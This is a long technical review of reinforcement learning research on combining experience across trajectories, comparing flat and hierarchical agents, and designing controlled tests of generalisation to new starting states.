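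Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, instead gave the policy an extra input, the estimated probability of reaching the goal. At test time, the policy receives the highest probability that the data supports. This method outperformed earlier supervised methods on stitching tasks, but it needs a way to estimate the probability. In their small example, the correct first action has a one-in-two chance of leading to the goal, even though no recorded trajectory contains both the action and the goal. A model that learns only from what followed each action would have to generalise to estimate this probability correctly.

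### Exact and generalised stitching

In most realistic tasks, two trajectories almost never pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room, where the ant's path will cross itself far more often than the fly's. Without a shared state, TD learning can pass value between trajectories only if the network assigns similar values to similar states. Stitching therefore depends partly on how the network generalises, and a Monte Carlo agent can use the same network.

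They therefore asked whether Monte Carlo agents can stitch too, and distinguished three kinds of test:

- **No stitching:** The training data contains complete trajectories from starts to goals, and the test uses new pairs of the same kind.
- **Exact stitching:** One training trajectory goes from the start to some state w, and another goes from the same w to the goal. None goes from the start to the goal.
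- **Generalised stitching:** One trajectory leaves the start and another arrives at the goal, but no state connects them. The agent has to bridge the gap between two different states.

They also call a test closed if the agent can solve it without leaving the states it encountered in training, and open if efficient solutions tend to leave those states. When an agent fails an open test, the success rate alone doesn't show whether it failed to combine its experience or its network gave bad values in unfamiliar states.

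### The block-moving experiments

Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on target positions. The grid has no walls, and every move is reversible. The agent succeeds only if every box ends up on a target. Each agent collected 500 million steps of its own experience, and the researchers ran five random seeds.

The main TD agent was DQN. The Monte Carlo agents included contrastive RL, which learns to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from unrelated ones. The researchers also tested a Monte Carlo version of DQN and both the TD and Monte Carlo versions of C-learning.

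The Quarters task tests exact stitching on a 6×6 grid divided into four quarters. In training, all the boxes begin in one quarter and their targets are in an adjacent one. In the test, the targets are in the diagonally opposite quarter, so the agent can solve it by making two familiar transfers in a row.

With one box, DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while contrastive RL and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse on the test than in training. The standard view of TD learning predicts this result. But DQN's test performance fell as the researchers added boxes, reaching 0% with four.

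The number of possible box arrangements helps to explain the decline. A direct solution to a training task keeps every box within the same two adjacent quarters. The table shows how many of all possible arrangements meet that condition. It excludes any other arrangements the agent comes across while exploring.

| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share with all boxes in two adjacent quarters |
|---|---|---|
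| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

The test with one box is effectively closed, and it becomes more open with each extra box. Agents could have stayed among familiar arrangements by moving every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any of them on, but Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw them carry one box straight to the diagonal quarter while others were still behind, which produced arrangements they had never seen. So the 0% result is good evidence that TD learning doesn't guarantee success, but weaker evidence that DQN had failed to link the two transfers.

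The Few-to-Many task removes this problem. On a 5×5 grid, some boxes start on their targets in training, but none do in the test. The agent has seen all the arrangements before but has never started an episode with every box out of place. The researchers classify this as a closed test of generalised stitching.

Here the Monte Carlo agents did much better. With four boxes, contrastive RL still performed well on the test after training that required it to move only three. With three boxes, one of which began on its target in training, the generalisation gap was fairly small for every method except Monte Carlo DQN, and almost zero for ordinary DQN. The researchers think Monte Carlo DQN did badly because it explored poorly. The gap grew for every method they compared when more boxes began on their targets in training.

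Some of contrastive RL's success may be ordinary learning, because nothing prevents an exploring agent from moving a box that is already on its target. Contrastive RL treats states from later in an episode as goals, so an episode in which the agent happened to move all three boxes would give it practice at the test task. Counting such state-goal pairs in the training data, as Ghugare and colleagues did for D4RL, would show how much of the success was ordinary learning.

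Using a larger critic (the network that estimates values) also improved test performance and narrowed the generalisation gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. The critic in most of the experiments had two hidden layers of 256 units, while the larger one had eight hidden layers of 1,024 units. Bortkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the difference between small and large networks was significantly greater than the difference between the two learning rules. In the abstract of a later version, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, they claim only that TD's advantage narrows as networks grow. They tested the larger critics only on the Few-to-Many task, so it is unclear whether size would have helped with four boxes in Quarters.

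They acknowledge that their world is simple, with six actions and a reward only for complete success, and that they tested only a few algorithms. Their agents also chose actions directly from the critic, so the results may not apply to agents that train a separate policy network. The effects of exploration and data collection are also open questions.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

Stitching should also let an agent that has practised only short journeys make long ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this horizon generalisation and link it to planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it chooses the same action whether it is given a distant goal or a suitable waypoint towards that goal.

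Suppose a policy takes the shortest route from any start to any goal up to six steps away. On the four-room map, G is 12 steps from N, and doorway e is halfway between them. If the policy is planning-invariant, it takes the same actions from N towards G as it would towards e. Once it reaches e, G is six steps away, which is within the policy's existing range. By the same argument, the policy can reach goals 24 steps away, then 48, and so on.

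A network can have this property by design if its estimates of distance obey the triangle inequality:

d(N, G) ≤ d(N, e) + d(e, G)

Such a distance is called a quasimetric if it can also differ by direction, as when an agent can jump down a cliff but not climb it. Myers and colleagues proved that a policy that follows a quasimetric is optimal for every pair of states if it is optimal for every pair closer than some fixed distance.

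Real agents succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. The researchers measured η, the fraction of the success rate that remains after one doubling. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive agents that used straight-line distance between their internal representations, and about 0.8 for one that used a quasimetric. If η stayed constant, these agents would keep 13% and 51% of their original success rates, respectively, when the goal was eight times as far away. None of them used TD learning. In a harder task, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away. Some methods generalised to longer distances, but none perfectly.

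Quasimetrics don't always help. In the Few-to-Many task, Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that using one slowed learning and widened the generalisation gap. They suspected this was because moving boxes from one arrangement to another takes as many steps as moving them back, so there was no asymmetry for the network to learn.

The theorem assumes that the agent can already reach nearby goals from everywhere, including the new start. This is demanding at M, where the agent may never have learned to go anywhere. Myers and colleagues explicitly leave unseen states out of their analysis. A flat agent can stitch a route from N if it passed through the area in other episodes, but stitching alone doesn't supply missing experience.

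Planning invariance also gives a test for implicit composition. If giving the agent waypoints from a planner greatly improves its success on distant goals, the agent wasn't composing the route well by itself. Most of the frozen policies that Farebrother and colleagues combined with a planner in the cube tasks showed this kind of improvement. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because a policy that acts at random doesn't benefit from waypoints either.

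### Newer evidence from mazes

More recent results are less favourable to Monte Carlo learning. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) used mazes from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. The training trajectories covered at most four cells, while the test journeys could span the entire maze.

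The researchers began with an agent that imitates recorded actions. They then trained a model to generate states the agent might reach later, and used these as extra training goals. A Monte Carlo version of the model learned from states that actually came later in each trajectory, and its predictions stayed within the range of single trajectories. Versions that also learned from their own predictions, as in TD learning, generated states the agent could reach only by joining several trajectories. The table shows average success over three seeds in four point mazes, where the agent controls a moving point.

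| Agent | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31% |
| Imitation with goals from a Monte Carlo model | 37% |
| Imitation with goals from a TD model | 45% |
| Imitation with goals from a model combining both | 79% |
| Contrastive RL | 4% |
| Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, a TD method | 35% |
| HIQL, a hierarchical agent that sets itself subgoals | 30% |

In the largest maze, the combined model raised success from 0% to 54%. Contrastive RL, which had done well at moving boxes, almost always failed. One likely reason is that the box-moving agents gathered their own data and could fill in missing connections by exploring, while the maze agents had only a fixed set of short trajectories.

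Even so, the learning rule doesn't fully explain the maze results. The Q-learning agent also did badly, and in two image-based mazes with a simulated ant, contrastive RL averaged 56%, the same as imitation with the combined model. Another approach is to change the network's representations by training them to predict later ones. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) reports that an imitation agent with this additional objective beat the other methods tested on OGBench on average.

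Whether flat or hierarchical agents do better also varies between experiments. In the point mazes, the best flat agent scored 79% and HIQL, which is hierarchical, scored 30%. But in *MSPR* (2026), a study of representations for reaching goals, HIQL did best in all five of the OGBench environments used to test stitching. In those where agents observed the state directly, it averaged 87%, compared with 61% for the best flat method.

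### Language models

Language models trained with reinforcement learning also lack explicit options, but they can learn separate skills, practise combining them, and then handle new combinations. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to study two skills, recalling facts learned in training and finding facts in a supplied text. Some models first learned the skills separately, while others first practised questions that needed both. All of them then received reinforcement learning on combined questions. Over three runs, the models that had learned the skills separately answered 48.8% of questions involving a relation absent from all the training questions, compared with 31.5% for the others. Learning the skills separately gave no advantage on new sequences of familiar relations (66.3% and 67.5%), which are closer to running known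 skills in a new order. The models also needed the reinforcement learning on combined questions. In a related experiment, a model that had practised only the separate skills answered 28% of the questions with new sequences, even after reinforcement learning on those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on single skills did not reliably transfer to compound tasks.

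### What this means for flat baselines

A researcher who claims that an agent needed skills to succeed from a new start has to show that a capable flat agent fails there. The flat agent's lack of skills isn't enough evidence, because the agent may combine its experience implicitly. On the four-room map, ordinary Q-learning could give N its correct value of 0.31 if the replay buffer contained the right steps from N to e and from e to G.

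The result also depends on which flat agent is tested. A small network may fail where a larger one would succeed, and a Monte Carlo agent may fail where a TD agent would succeed, or the reverse. This applies to the DQN agents that Piriyakulkij and colleagues compare with AgentOWL. If such an agent fails, its training scores show whether it had learned the task, and its replay buffer shows whether it had any experience near the new start. If the flat agent never visited that area but the hierarchical agent did while learning its skills, the flat agent lacked data and the hierarchical agent had an advantage unrelated to composition.

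## Which comparisons show that hierarchy made the difference?

Suppose a hierarchical agent reaches G from N on the four-room map every time, and a flat agent never does. It is tempting to conclude that the hierarchical agent succeeded because it could chain its skills. But it may differ from the flat agent in several ways, and any of them could explain the result:

- better exploration, because following one skill for many steps takes the agent further from S than random single moves do;
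- more varied data, because practising the doorway skills takes the agent through parts of the map that it would otherwise miss;
- sub-goal rewards, such as a reward for reaching each doorway, when the flat agent gets a reward only at G;
- hand-made state features, such as a list of objects and their positions in place of the raw screen;
- a world model to plan with;
- extra skills, such as the return option that Piriyakulkij and colleagues added in Private Eye, for which the flat agents had no equivalent;
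- the hierarchy itself, meaning that the agent chooses among whole skills instead of single moves.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares flat and hierarchical control in a robot experiment. The flat robot, controlled by a single network that turns images and instructions into movements, put 3 of 15 fruits in the right place. A simple hierarchical system placed 9 correctly, and a better-designed one placed 12. But the hierarchical systems also had a second pretrained model that planned the steps, so the improvement from 3 to 9 may come as much from that model's knowledge as from the hierarchy.

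A hierarchical planner may also do better because its network is larger, which is easy to check by enlarging the flat model. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does this on a block-pushing task. On the harder version of the task, a flat model with 44 million parameters succeeded 17% of the time, and one with 98 million succeeded 15% of the time. A hierarchical model with 94 million parameters succeeded 61% of the time, so its size doesn't explain its advantage.

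### Separating exploration from learning

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough attempt to separate these advantages. It used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. Over 10 million steps, hierarchical agents learned these tasks well, while flat agents made almost no progress.

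The best hierarchical agent, HIRO, has a high-level policy that sets a target position every ten steps and a low-level policy that moves the robot towards it. Its high-level decisions therefore last ten steps instead of one, and specify positions instead of joint movements. Either property could help the agent explore or learn from experience it has already collected.

The researchers first varied how long each high-level decision lasted, separately for learning and exploration. For learning, decisions only needed to cover more than one step, and longer intervals brought no consistent benefit. For exploration, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks. But even an agent that chose a new target at every step made some progress, so duration alone didn't explain the gap.

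Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. Each training batch drew 70% of its experience from the shadow agent and 30% from HIRO. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. If learning from joint movements were the main obstacle, it should still have failed.

The shadow agent needed multi-step rewards, meaning that its learning target summed the real rewards from several steps and then added an estimate of later rewards. Three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but no access to HIRO's experience still made almost no progress, which suggests that the experience made the difference.

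Finally, they looked for ways that flat agents could collect good experience themselves:

- Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task and another to reach randomly chosen goals. During data collection, it picks one of them at random every few steps, with an 80% chance of picking the task policy.
- Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task and switches among them at random.

Neither Explore & Exploit nor Switching Ensemble has a high-level policy that learns what to do next. Explore & Exploit roughly matched the hierarchical agents on every task except one that combined a maze with block-pushing, and Switching Ensemble did so on every task except one where a block obstructed the route. On each task, therefore, at least one flat method came close to the hierarchical agents' performance. The table summarises the conclusions.

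| Property of high-level decisions | Did it help learning? | Did it help exploration? |
|---|---|---|
| They last several steps | Yes, but multi-step rewards gave the same benefit | Yes |
| They concern positions instead of joints | No | Yes |

The flat methods also relied on a separate network for each policy. Combining the networks made both methods and HIRO perform worse, so a flat baseline with one shared network might have had a disadvantage unrelated to hierarchy.

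This is strong evidence that exploration explained most of the advantage on these tasks. It is much weaker evidence about new starts, because Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer. A flat agent could explore well enough to learn a task from S and still fail at N, where a hierarchy might help. The experiments also covered only hierarchies that make decisions at fixed intervals.

### When options slow learning down

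An earlier study, *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), found that researchers had been crediting options with the benefits of experience replay. In a common type of experiment, an agent began with ordinary Q-learning, identified useful subgoals partway through, and learned options for them by replaying its stored experience. It then learned faster than an agent that had neither options nor replay.

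They repeated this in a four-room grid with the goal near the bottom-right corner, adding an agent that replayed its experience without creating options. Over 50 runs, the replay agent improved as much as the agent with options. Modern DQN agents already use replay, but researchers could make the same mistake with any technique they use only to train the skills.

The timing of options mattered too. Agents that could use perfect doorway options everywhere from the start learned more slowly than agents with no options. Before an agent has found the goal, it chooses more or less at random, and each option it picks takes it back to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With four single-step moves and four options available, it would pick five moves in a row only about once in 32 tries, and most of those moves would go the wrong way.

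The same options sped up learning when the agent received them after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the goal room, which requires someone to know which room that is. The agent also learned quickly if it could use only options outside the goal room and only single moves inside it. This reduced the states it had to learn about from 104 to fewer than 30.

Options neither helped nor harmed agents that learned with optimistic initialisation, even when one option led straight to the goal. This popular way to improve exploration starts every Q-value high, so the agent keeps trying alternatives until it has learned that they are worse.

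A hierarchical agent can therefore train badly even when its skills are good. This problem does not arise when a planner with frozen skills and an accurate model chooses a chain at N, but it could if a high-level policy still had to learn from N by trial and error.

### Later evidence on exploration, rewards and skill quality

Theory also suggests that skills should mainly help exploration. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) analyses deterministic environments with a reward only at the goal. It measures the difficulty of learning from existing experience as the number of available choices multiplied by the length of the shortest solution. The difficulty of exploration depends on how likely random choices are to reach the goal.

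On the four-room map, a flat agent at N chooses among 4 moves and needs 12 steps, so its learning difficulty is 4 × 12 = 48. With the five skills added, it chooses among 9 options and needs only two steps, so the difficulty falls to 9 × 2 = 18. Counting only the shortest solutions, random choices succeed about once in 168,000 attempts with moves alone and once in 81 with the skills added. The skills therefore make learning less than three times easier but raise the chance of finding the goal through exploration about 2,000-fold. These figures leave out the training needed to learn the skills. The same analysis shows that skills consisting of a fixed sequence of moves can make both learning and exploration harder.

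The effect of sub-goal rewards is harder to separate from the effect of hierarchy. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) compared flat and hierarchical agents, each with and without extra rewards for useful behaviours. In NetHack, where the extra reward was for gaining health, the hierarchical agent with extra rewards had the highest score after 30 billion steps, and the other three had similar, lower scores. The same type of agent succeeded about 70% of the time in a G-shaped maze, where the agent has to move away from a nearby goal to get around a wall. The other three never succeeded there. Flat agents solved the standard mazes after enough training.

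This four-way design is good because it tests each ingredient alone and both together. Its weakness is that the flat agent received the extra rewards as a weighted sum with the task reward. In the maze, the extra rewards were for moving in each of four directions, and a fixed sum of rewards for moving left and right can favour only one of them. In NetHack, rewarding health discouraged the flat agent from fighting. A flat agent that learned each behaviour as a separate goal would have been a stronger test.

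Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, extended this agent so that its high-level policy could mix several rewards and change the mix during play. They then tested whether it did well because it could reason further ahead. If so, giving distant rewards more weight in the high-level policy should have helped, but changing its discount factor had little effect. They concluded that the benefit came from exploration. A flat agent could also get some of this benefit. When rewarded for returning to earlier levels of the dungeon, it found a side branch much more often than a flat agent without that reward.

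When agents learn from the same fixed dataset, none of them explores, so exploration can't explain why a hierarchical agent does better. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) compared agents trained this way on a simulated ant in a large maze. The hierarchical agent HIQL succeeded 90% of the time and a comparable flat agent 16%. Zhou and Kao suspected that the flat agent couldn't tell which action was slightly better for reaching a distant goal. When they used nearby subgoals to judge the flat agent's actions during training, its success rate rose to 55%.

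They attribute the remaining gap to the recorded data, in which an action is more likely to be a good way of reaching a state a few steps later than a good way of reaching a distant goal. HIQL's low-level policy trains only on nearby goals, so it has more good examples to learn from. They then trained a flat policy, SAW, to choose the actions that a subgoal-reaching policy would choose. Across 20 datasets, SAW matched or beat the best existing methods.

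Two hierarchical agents can also differ in the quality of their skills. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by exchanging parts between a weaker and a stronger agent. Giving the weaker agent the stronger one's low-level policy raised its success rate by a relative 30%, 90% and 74% in three mazes. Giving it the stronger one's high-level policy changed its success rate by +19%, −23% and −14%. The weaker agent was evidently already choosing reasonable subgoals but was bad at reaching them.

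In their overview, Klissarov and colleagues treat exploration, transfer, and learning which decisions led to a reward as separate potential benefits of hierarchy. They also warn that a hierarchy poorly suited to the problem can slow learning. The evidence for better exploration is fairly strong, but success from a new starting state with frozen skills is mainly a question of transfer.

### Giving every agent the same abstraction

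One way to compare methods fairly is to give every agent the same skills and state features. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) does this in a crafting game and in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on NetHack. The agent sees a list of objects and their attributes, such as a potion in the inventory. It chooses a change, such as making the potion "used", and uses a ready-made skill to attempt it.

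Their own agent, MEAD, plans with a learned world model that predicts whether a chosen change will succeed. They compared it with DreamerV3 and MuZero, which also learn world models, and with PPO, which does not. All four agents chose among the same skills using the same description of the game.

In MiniHack, PPO needed around 10 million frames to learn the tasks, DreamerV3 needed hundreds of thousands, and MEAD needed about a tenth as many as DreamerV3. Because every agent had the skills, neither the skills nor the object list can explain these differences.

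The researchers also plotted published results for flat agents that played MiniHack directly. Three of these agents did badly even after 50 million frames. A fourth, with a better exploration method, did well but learned more slowly than PPO with the abstraction. This suggests that the abstraction helped a great deal. But the flat agents had neither the skills nor the object list, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered. A flat agent that saw the object list but chose its own moves would have helped to separate their effects.

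The frame counts also don't include the work of making the skills. In the main MiniHack experiments, the skills were hand-written. When the researchers trained them instead, the training curves covered about 20 million frames, far more than MEAD then needed to learn a task. The hand-written skills succeeded about 90% of the time on average, but as little as 10% of the time from some states.

MEAD also transferred better than the other agents. It practised for 200,000 frames in an environment with many objects and no task reward, and then did well on new tasks immediately. DreamerV3, after practising with a similar exploration reward, got almost no reward on the new tasks during roughly 50,000 frames of further training. Rewarding DreamerV3 for using the objects during practice helped, but it still did worse than MEAD.

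A harder task had at least six high-level steps instead of three. The agent had to pick up two objects, use one to levitate and then use the other to cast a freezing spell. MEAD had practised only with freezing objects, and this time it did not succeed without further training. It eventually learned to solve the task in most attempts, while the other agents never did. Zero-shot composition on this task therefore required a model that could correctly predict what would happen with unfamiliar objects and in a longer sequence, as well as the right skills and a good planner.

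### Controls for a new start

The table lists controls for an experiment in which a hierarchical agent with frozen skills succeeds from N. Unless stated otherwise, the training data excludes N.

| Control | What it holds equal | What success would mean | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | Start, moves and time limit | The test is too easy to show much | Reaching G takes some competence |
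| Flat agent with equal data | All training experience, including that used to learn skills | The data was sufficient without options | This flat agent couldn't use the data, perhaps because of its network or learning rule |
| Flat agent trained from varied starts | Goal and number of training steps | Wider practice can replace chaining | Varied starts were not enough within this budget |
| Flat agent with the same sub-goal rewards and extra skills, learned as goals | Rewards and subtasks practised | The extra practice explains the result | Chaining probably mattered, if the agent had learned the subtasks |
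| Options without a world model | Frozen skills and training data | A trained selector is enough | The model or planner mattered, if the selector had learned its training tasks |
| World model without options | Training data and planning time | Planning with single moves is enough | Planning with skills helped, if the single-move model was accurate |
| Random choice of options | Frozen skills and time limit | The choice of skills hardly matters | The agent's way of choosing mattered |
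| Correct sequence given by hand | Frozen skills | The skills and hand-offs work, so the agent's contribution was finding the sequence | A skill or hand-off failed, and the full agent must have adapted or taken another route |
| Agent trained at N | Algorithm, network and number of training steps | The start is solvable, and the score is a useful reference | N is too hard for this algorithm, or training went wrong |

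"Equal data" can mean that both agents collect their own experience over the same number of steps, or that the flat agent learns from the hierarchical agent's recorded experience. In the first case, exploration could still explain the difference between them. The second largely rules that out, but the flat agent may do badly because it never gets to try its own policy and correct its mistakes. Nachum and colleagues' mixture of recorded and new experience was a reasonable compromise. Running both versions would be better, because if the flat agent succeeded only with the hierarchical agent's experience, that would suggest exploration was the main obstacle.

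If the hierarchical agent learns an extra skill for returning from M to S, a goal-conditioned flat agent should get the same amount of practice at reaching S from M. The flat agent may then be able to reach S from M when its goal is S, and G from S when its goal is G, but still fail to reach G from M because that requires joining the two routes. This failure would be much better evidence for the value of chaining than the failure of a flat agent that had never practised at M.

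An agent that chooses options at random needs a strict limit on attempts. Without one, someone who saw only its final success rate might think it had a good planner. If the only successful pair at N is the doorway skill followed by the goal skill, a random pair works one time in 25. But an agent that could restart at N and try 50 random pairs would succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

Training an agent at N is a check on the test. If that agent also fails there, another agent's failure at N is not good evidence of poor generalisation. The check can also go wrong, as it did when Witty and colleagues removed enemies from Amidar, so a low score from the agent trained at N is a reason to inspect its training before drawing any conclusion about N.

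### Is a fully matched flat agent really flat?

Some of the flat agents described above look somewhat hierarchical. Explore & Exploit has one policy for reaching positions and another for the task, and SAW learns from a policy that reaches subgoals. If researchers keep adding features of hierarchical agents to a flat agent, it will eventually have reusable skills and a way of choosing among them. A defender of hierarchy could fairly object that such an agent is actually hierarchical, so its success is not evidence against hierarchy.

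A matched control should still differ in the component under test, so the objection applies only to an agent matched in every respect. Researchers therefore need to specify what they mean by "hierarchy" before choosing the control. For zero-shot composition, the relevant component is the ability to call skills as units and choose their order at test time. A flat agent can have the same data, rewards and subtasks without that ability.

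By this standard, SAW is flat because at test time it receives the current state and the final goal and outputs a single action, with nothing choosing subgoals for it. Its success shows that subgoals were useful in training and that the trained agent did not need them at test time. A goal-conditioned policy that receives waypoints from a planner is part of a hierarchy, even if its designers call the policy flat. The frozen policies that Farebrother and colleagues combined with a planner are an example.

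The standard doesn't settle every case, since a large network might learn something like subgoals internally. But if a single network succeeds from N without separate skills or a planner, the designers did not need to build them in.

### Necessary, cheaper or automatic

Klissarov and colleagues note that in a fully observed environment, primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy. A claim that a task "needs" hierarchy must therefore be about learning, usually with limited data or computation.

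One flat agent that succeeds within the limit is enough to refute the claim that none can, but a failure is evidence only against the particular agent tested. The robot tasks that Nachum and colleagues used had seemed too hard for flat agents until the researchers tried flat agents with better exploration.

A more practical claim is that hierarchy reduced the training needed to succeed, but that training must include discovering the skills and learning any world model. Suppose that learning a library of skills takes a million extra steps and saves 50,000 steps of retraining at each new start. The savings would equal the extra training after 20 new starts, so an experiment with only one would make the library look inefficient. The length of training can also change the result. In NetHack, Matthews and colleagues found that their hierarchical agent learned more slowly than the flat agents at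 first and overtook them only after about 5 billion steps.

Hierarchy can also make success automatic, meaning that the agent finds the right chain of skills by itself. Suppose the frozen skills reach G from N when a person supplies the sequence, and a flat agent does so after retraining at N. A hierarchical agent that needs neither the person nor the retraining has a real advantage, even though hierarchy was not necessary. To claim this advantage, researchers have to check that nobody gave the agent the answer in another form. Oh and colleagues gave their agent its instructions in the right order, and one of the successful agents in Jong and colleagues' experiments relied on a rule about which room contained the goal.

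## How should a test of new starts be designed and analysed?

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared AgentOWL with DQN on a task in which a robot stacks blocks. DQN succeeded in 73 of 100 episodes that started from a layout it had never trained on. That score depends on which layout the researchers held out, how the training run went, and chance during the 100 episodes. A good test separates these influences, and most of the work needed to do so comes before training.

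### Before the test

1. State the claim, including how large an effect would count. On the four-room map, the claim might be that an agent trained only from S, with all its weights frozen, reaches G within 40 steps on its first attempt from most cells in N's room. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, decided in advance that an agent with memory would have to beat a memoryless one of the same size by 15 points. The difference turned out to be 3.3 points, which was statistically significant but too small to support the claim.
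2. Define the population of starts, meaning all the starts the claim is about and how often each should count. For robots, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats this as a probability distribution over objects, lighting and positions, and aims to estimate the average performance over it. "Every cell in N's room" and "every cell on the map" are different populations, and the same agent may do well on one and badly on the other.
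3. Draw the test starts at random from that population and lock them before training. Any tuning has to use other starts, because choosing the best of 20 versions by their test scores makes the test part of training. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) used a benchmark's 50 fixed starting states per task, plus 1,000 new ones that played no part in training or in deciding which policy to keep. Reveron-Fonseca opened a sealed set of 64 maps only after fixing the analysis, and the software refused to open it again for a different one.
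4. Log the states the agent visits in training, including while it learns its skills and its world model. For each test start, count how many episodes began there, how many passed through, and how many attempted the tested goal from there. At N, the first and last counts could be zero even if the agent had passed through a thousand times.
5. Measure how far each test start is from the nearest logged state.

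If states are discrete, researchers can check for exact matches. Reveron-Fonseca gave each map a digital fingerprint based on its layout, the agent's position and direction, and what the agent was carrying, then removed duplicates. This check is worth doing even when a procedure is supposed to produce new states. Witty and colleagues warn that a few random actions can leave an agent in a state it would have reached anyway.

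### Why measures of distance disagree

The simplest measure of distance compares images. If a picture of the four-room map shows the agent as one coloured square, moving the agent to any other cell changes exactly two squares, the one it left and the one it now occupies. By this measure, N is as far from the next cell as from the opposite corner of the map.

Measuring distance in the true state variables, such as coordinates, solves this problem but ignores walls. The cell two below N and the nearest cell on the other side of the wall are two squares apart, but walking between them takes eight steps. Counting steps is better, but a measure based only on position can't account for a locked door. Locking e would change one square of the picture and leave the agent's position the same, but it would lengthen the shortest route from N to G from 12 steps to 32. The researcher therefore has to decide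 which variables to include and how much weight to give each.

Similarity between states can also be measured from the activity in the network's layers, and this measure tracked failure in Amidar. It shows which states this particular network represents similarly, and the input encoding can distort it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues represent each coordinate as a set of sine and cosine values, an encoding common in language models. They first used it on Atari coordinates, which range over hundreds of pixels. In the 60 cm workspace of the block-stacking robot, it gave some distant positions more similar encodings than close ones, so they rescaled it.

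Even with a good encoding, a short distance in network features doesn't mean that a start is safe. A network that ignores whether a door is locked may give N the same features either way, and send the agent to the locked door. Features also don't exist until the network is trained, and they differ between training runs. It makes sense to choose test starts using steps and a list of what has changed, and to use feature distance afterwards to help explain failures.

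### Holding out combinations

Researchers can also hold out a combination of familiar features. In the block-stacking test, the red block began in one of four positions and the green block in one of four others, which makes 16 layouts. Piriyakulkij and colleagues trained on 15 of them. Each position in the held-out layout appeared in three training layouts, but the two never appeared together. DQN succeeded 96% of the time on the training layouts and 73% on the held-out one, while AgentOWL scored 98% and 100%.

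With only one held-out layout, DQN's performance could have dropped partly because that layout is harder. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment in four rounds, training new agents each time. The letter in each cell below marks the round in which that layout is held out.

| | Green 1 | Green 2 | Green 3 | Green 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Red 2 | D | A | B | C |
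| Red 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Red 4 | B | C | D | A |

In every round, the agent trains on 12 layouts, in which each block position appears three times. By the end, each layout has been new in one round and familiar in three, so differences in difficulty between layouts can't explain the average gap between new and familiar ones.

An agent may also pass through unfamiliar states on the way from a familiar start to a familiar goal, as in the open tests of Bortkiewicz and colleagues. Logging the states visited during the test and comparing them with the training log would show whether this happened.

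### Changing one factor at a time

If the test start differs from the training start in several ways, a failure could be due to any of them. Witty and colleagues point out this problem with starts taken from the middle of another player's game, where the player, the enemies and the covered segments may all have changed. The experimenter can avoid it by setting the simulator's state directly, loading the usual start and making one edit, which can be adding an object, removing one, or changing a property such as an object's position.

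Weltevrede and colleagues used reachable and unreachable test sets that differed only in their doorways, so any difference in scores between the two must come from the doorways.

Some problems appear only when two changes occur together. To test how a new starting position and a locked door affect an agent, researchers need four conditions: the usual start, the new position alone, the locked door alone, and both. An agent might cope with either change alone but fail with both, because the door only matters from the new position.

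Editing the simulator can also introduce unintended changes. If an agent receives the last four frames of a game, all four need to fit the new start, because frames left over from the old start would be a second change. The same applies to timers and anything stored in the agent's memory. Training a separate agent on the edited start shows whether the task is still solvable, and is one of the controls from the comparison of flat and hierarchical agents.

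### Finding where the chain fails

A success rate for the whole chain doesn't show which part went wrong. If the simulator can save and restore its state, researchers can test the parts separately with the skills frozen:

1. Run the first skill alone from the new start. Record how often it reaches its subgoal, and save the exact state in which each attempt ends.
2. Restore the saved states from the successful attempts and run the next skill from each of them.
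3. Run each skill from the states where it began in training.
4. Run the whole chain from the new start with the correct order supplied.
5. Run the agent normally, so that it has to choose the order itself.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The first skill fails from the new start but works from its training starts | The skill has not generalised to the start |
| The first skill works, but the next fails from the saved states and works from its training starts | The hand-off |
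| A skill fails even from its training starts | The skill was never reliable |
| The chain works when the order is supplied, but the agent fails by itself | The agent's choice of skills |
| Each skill works separately, but the chain fails even with the correct order | Something that the separate tests reset, such as the time limit |

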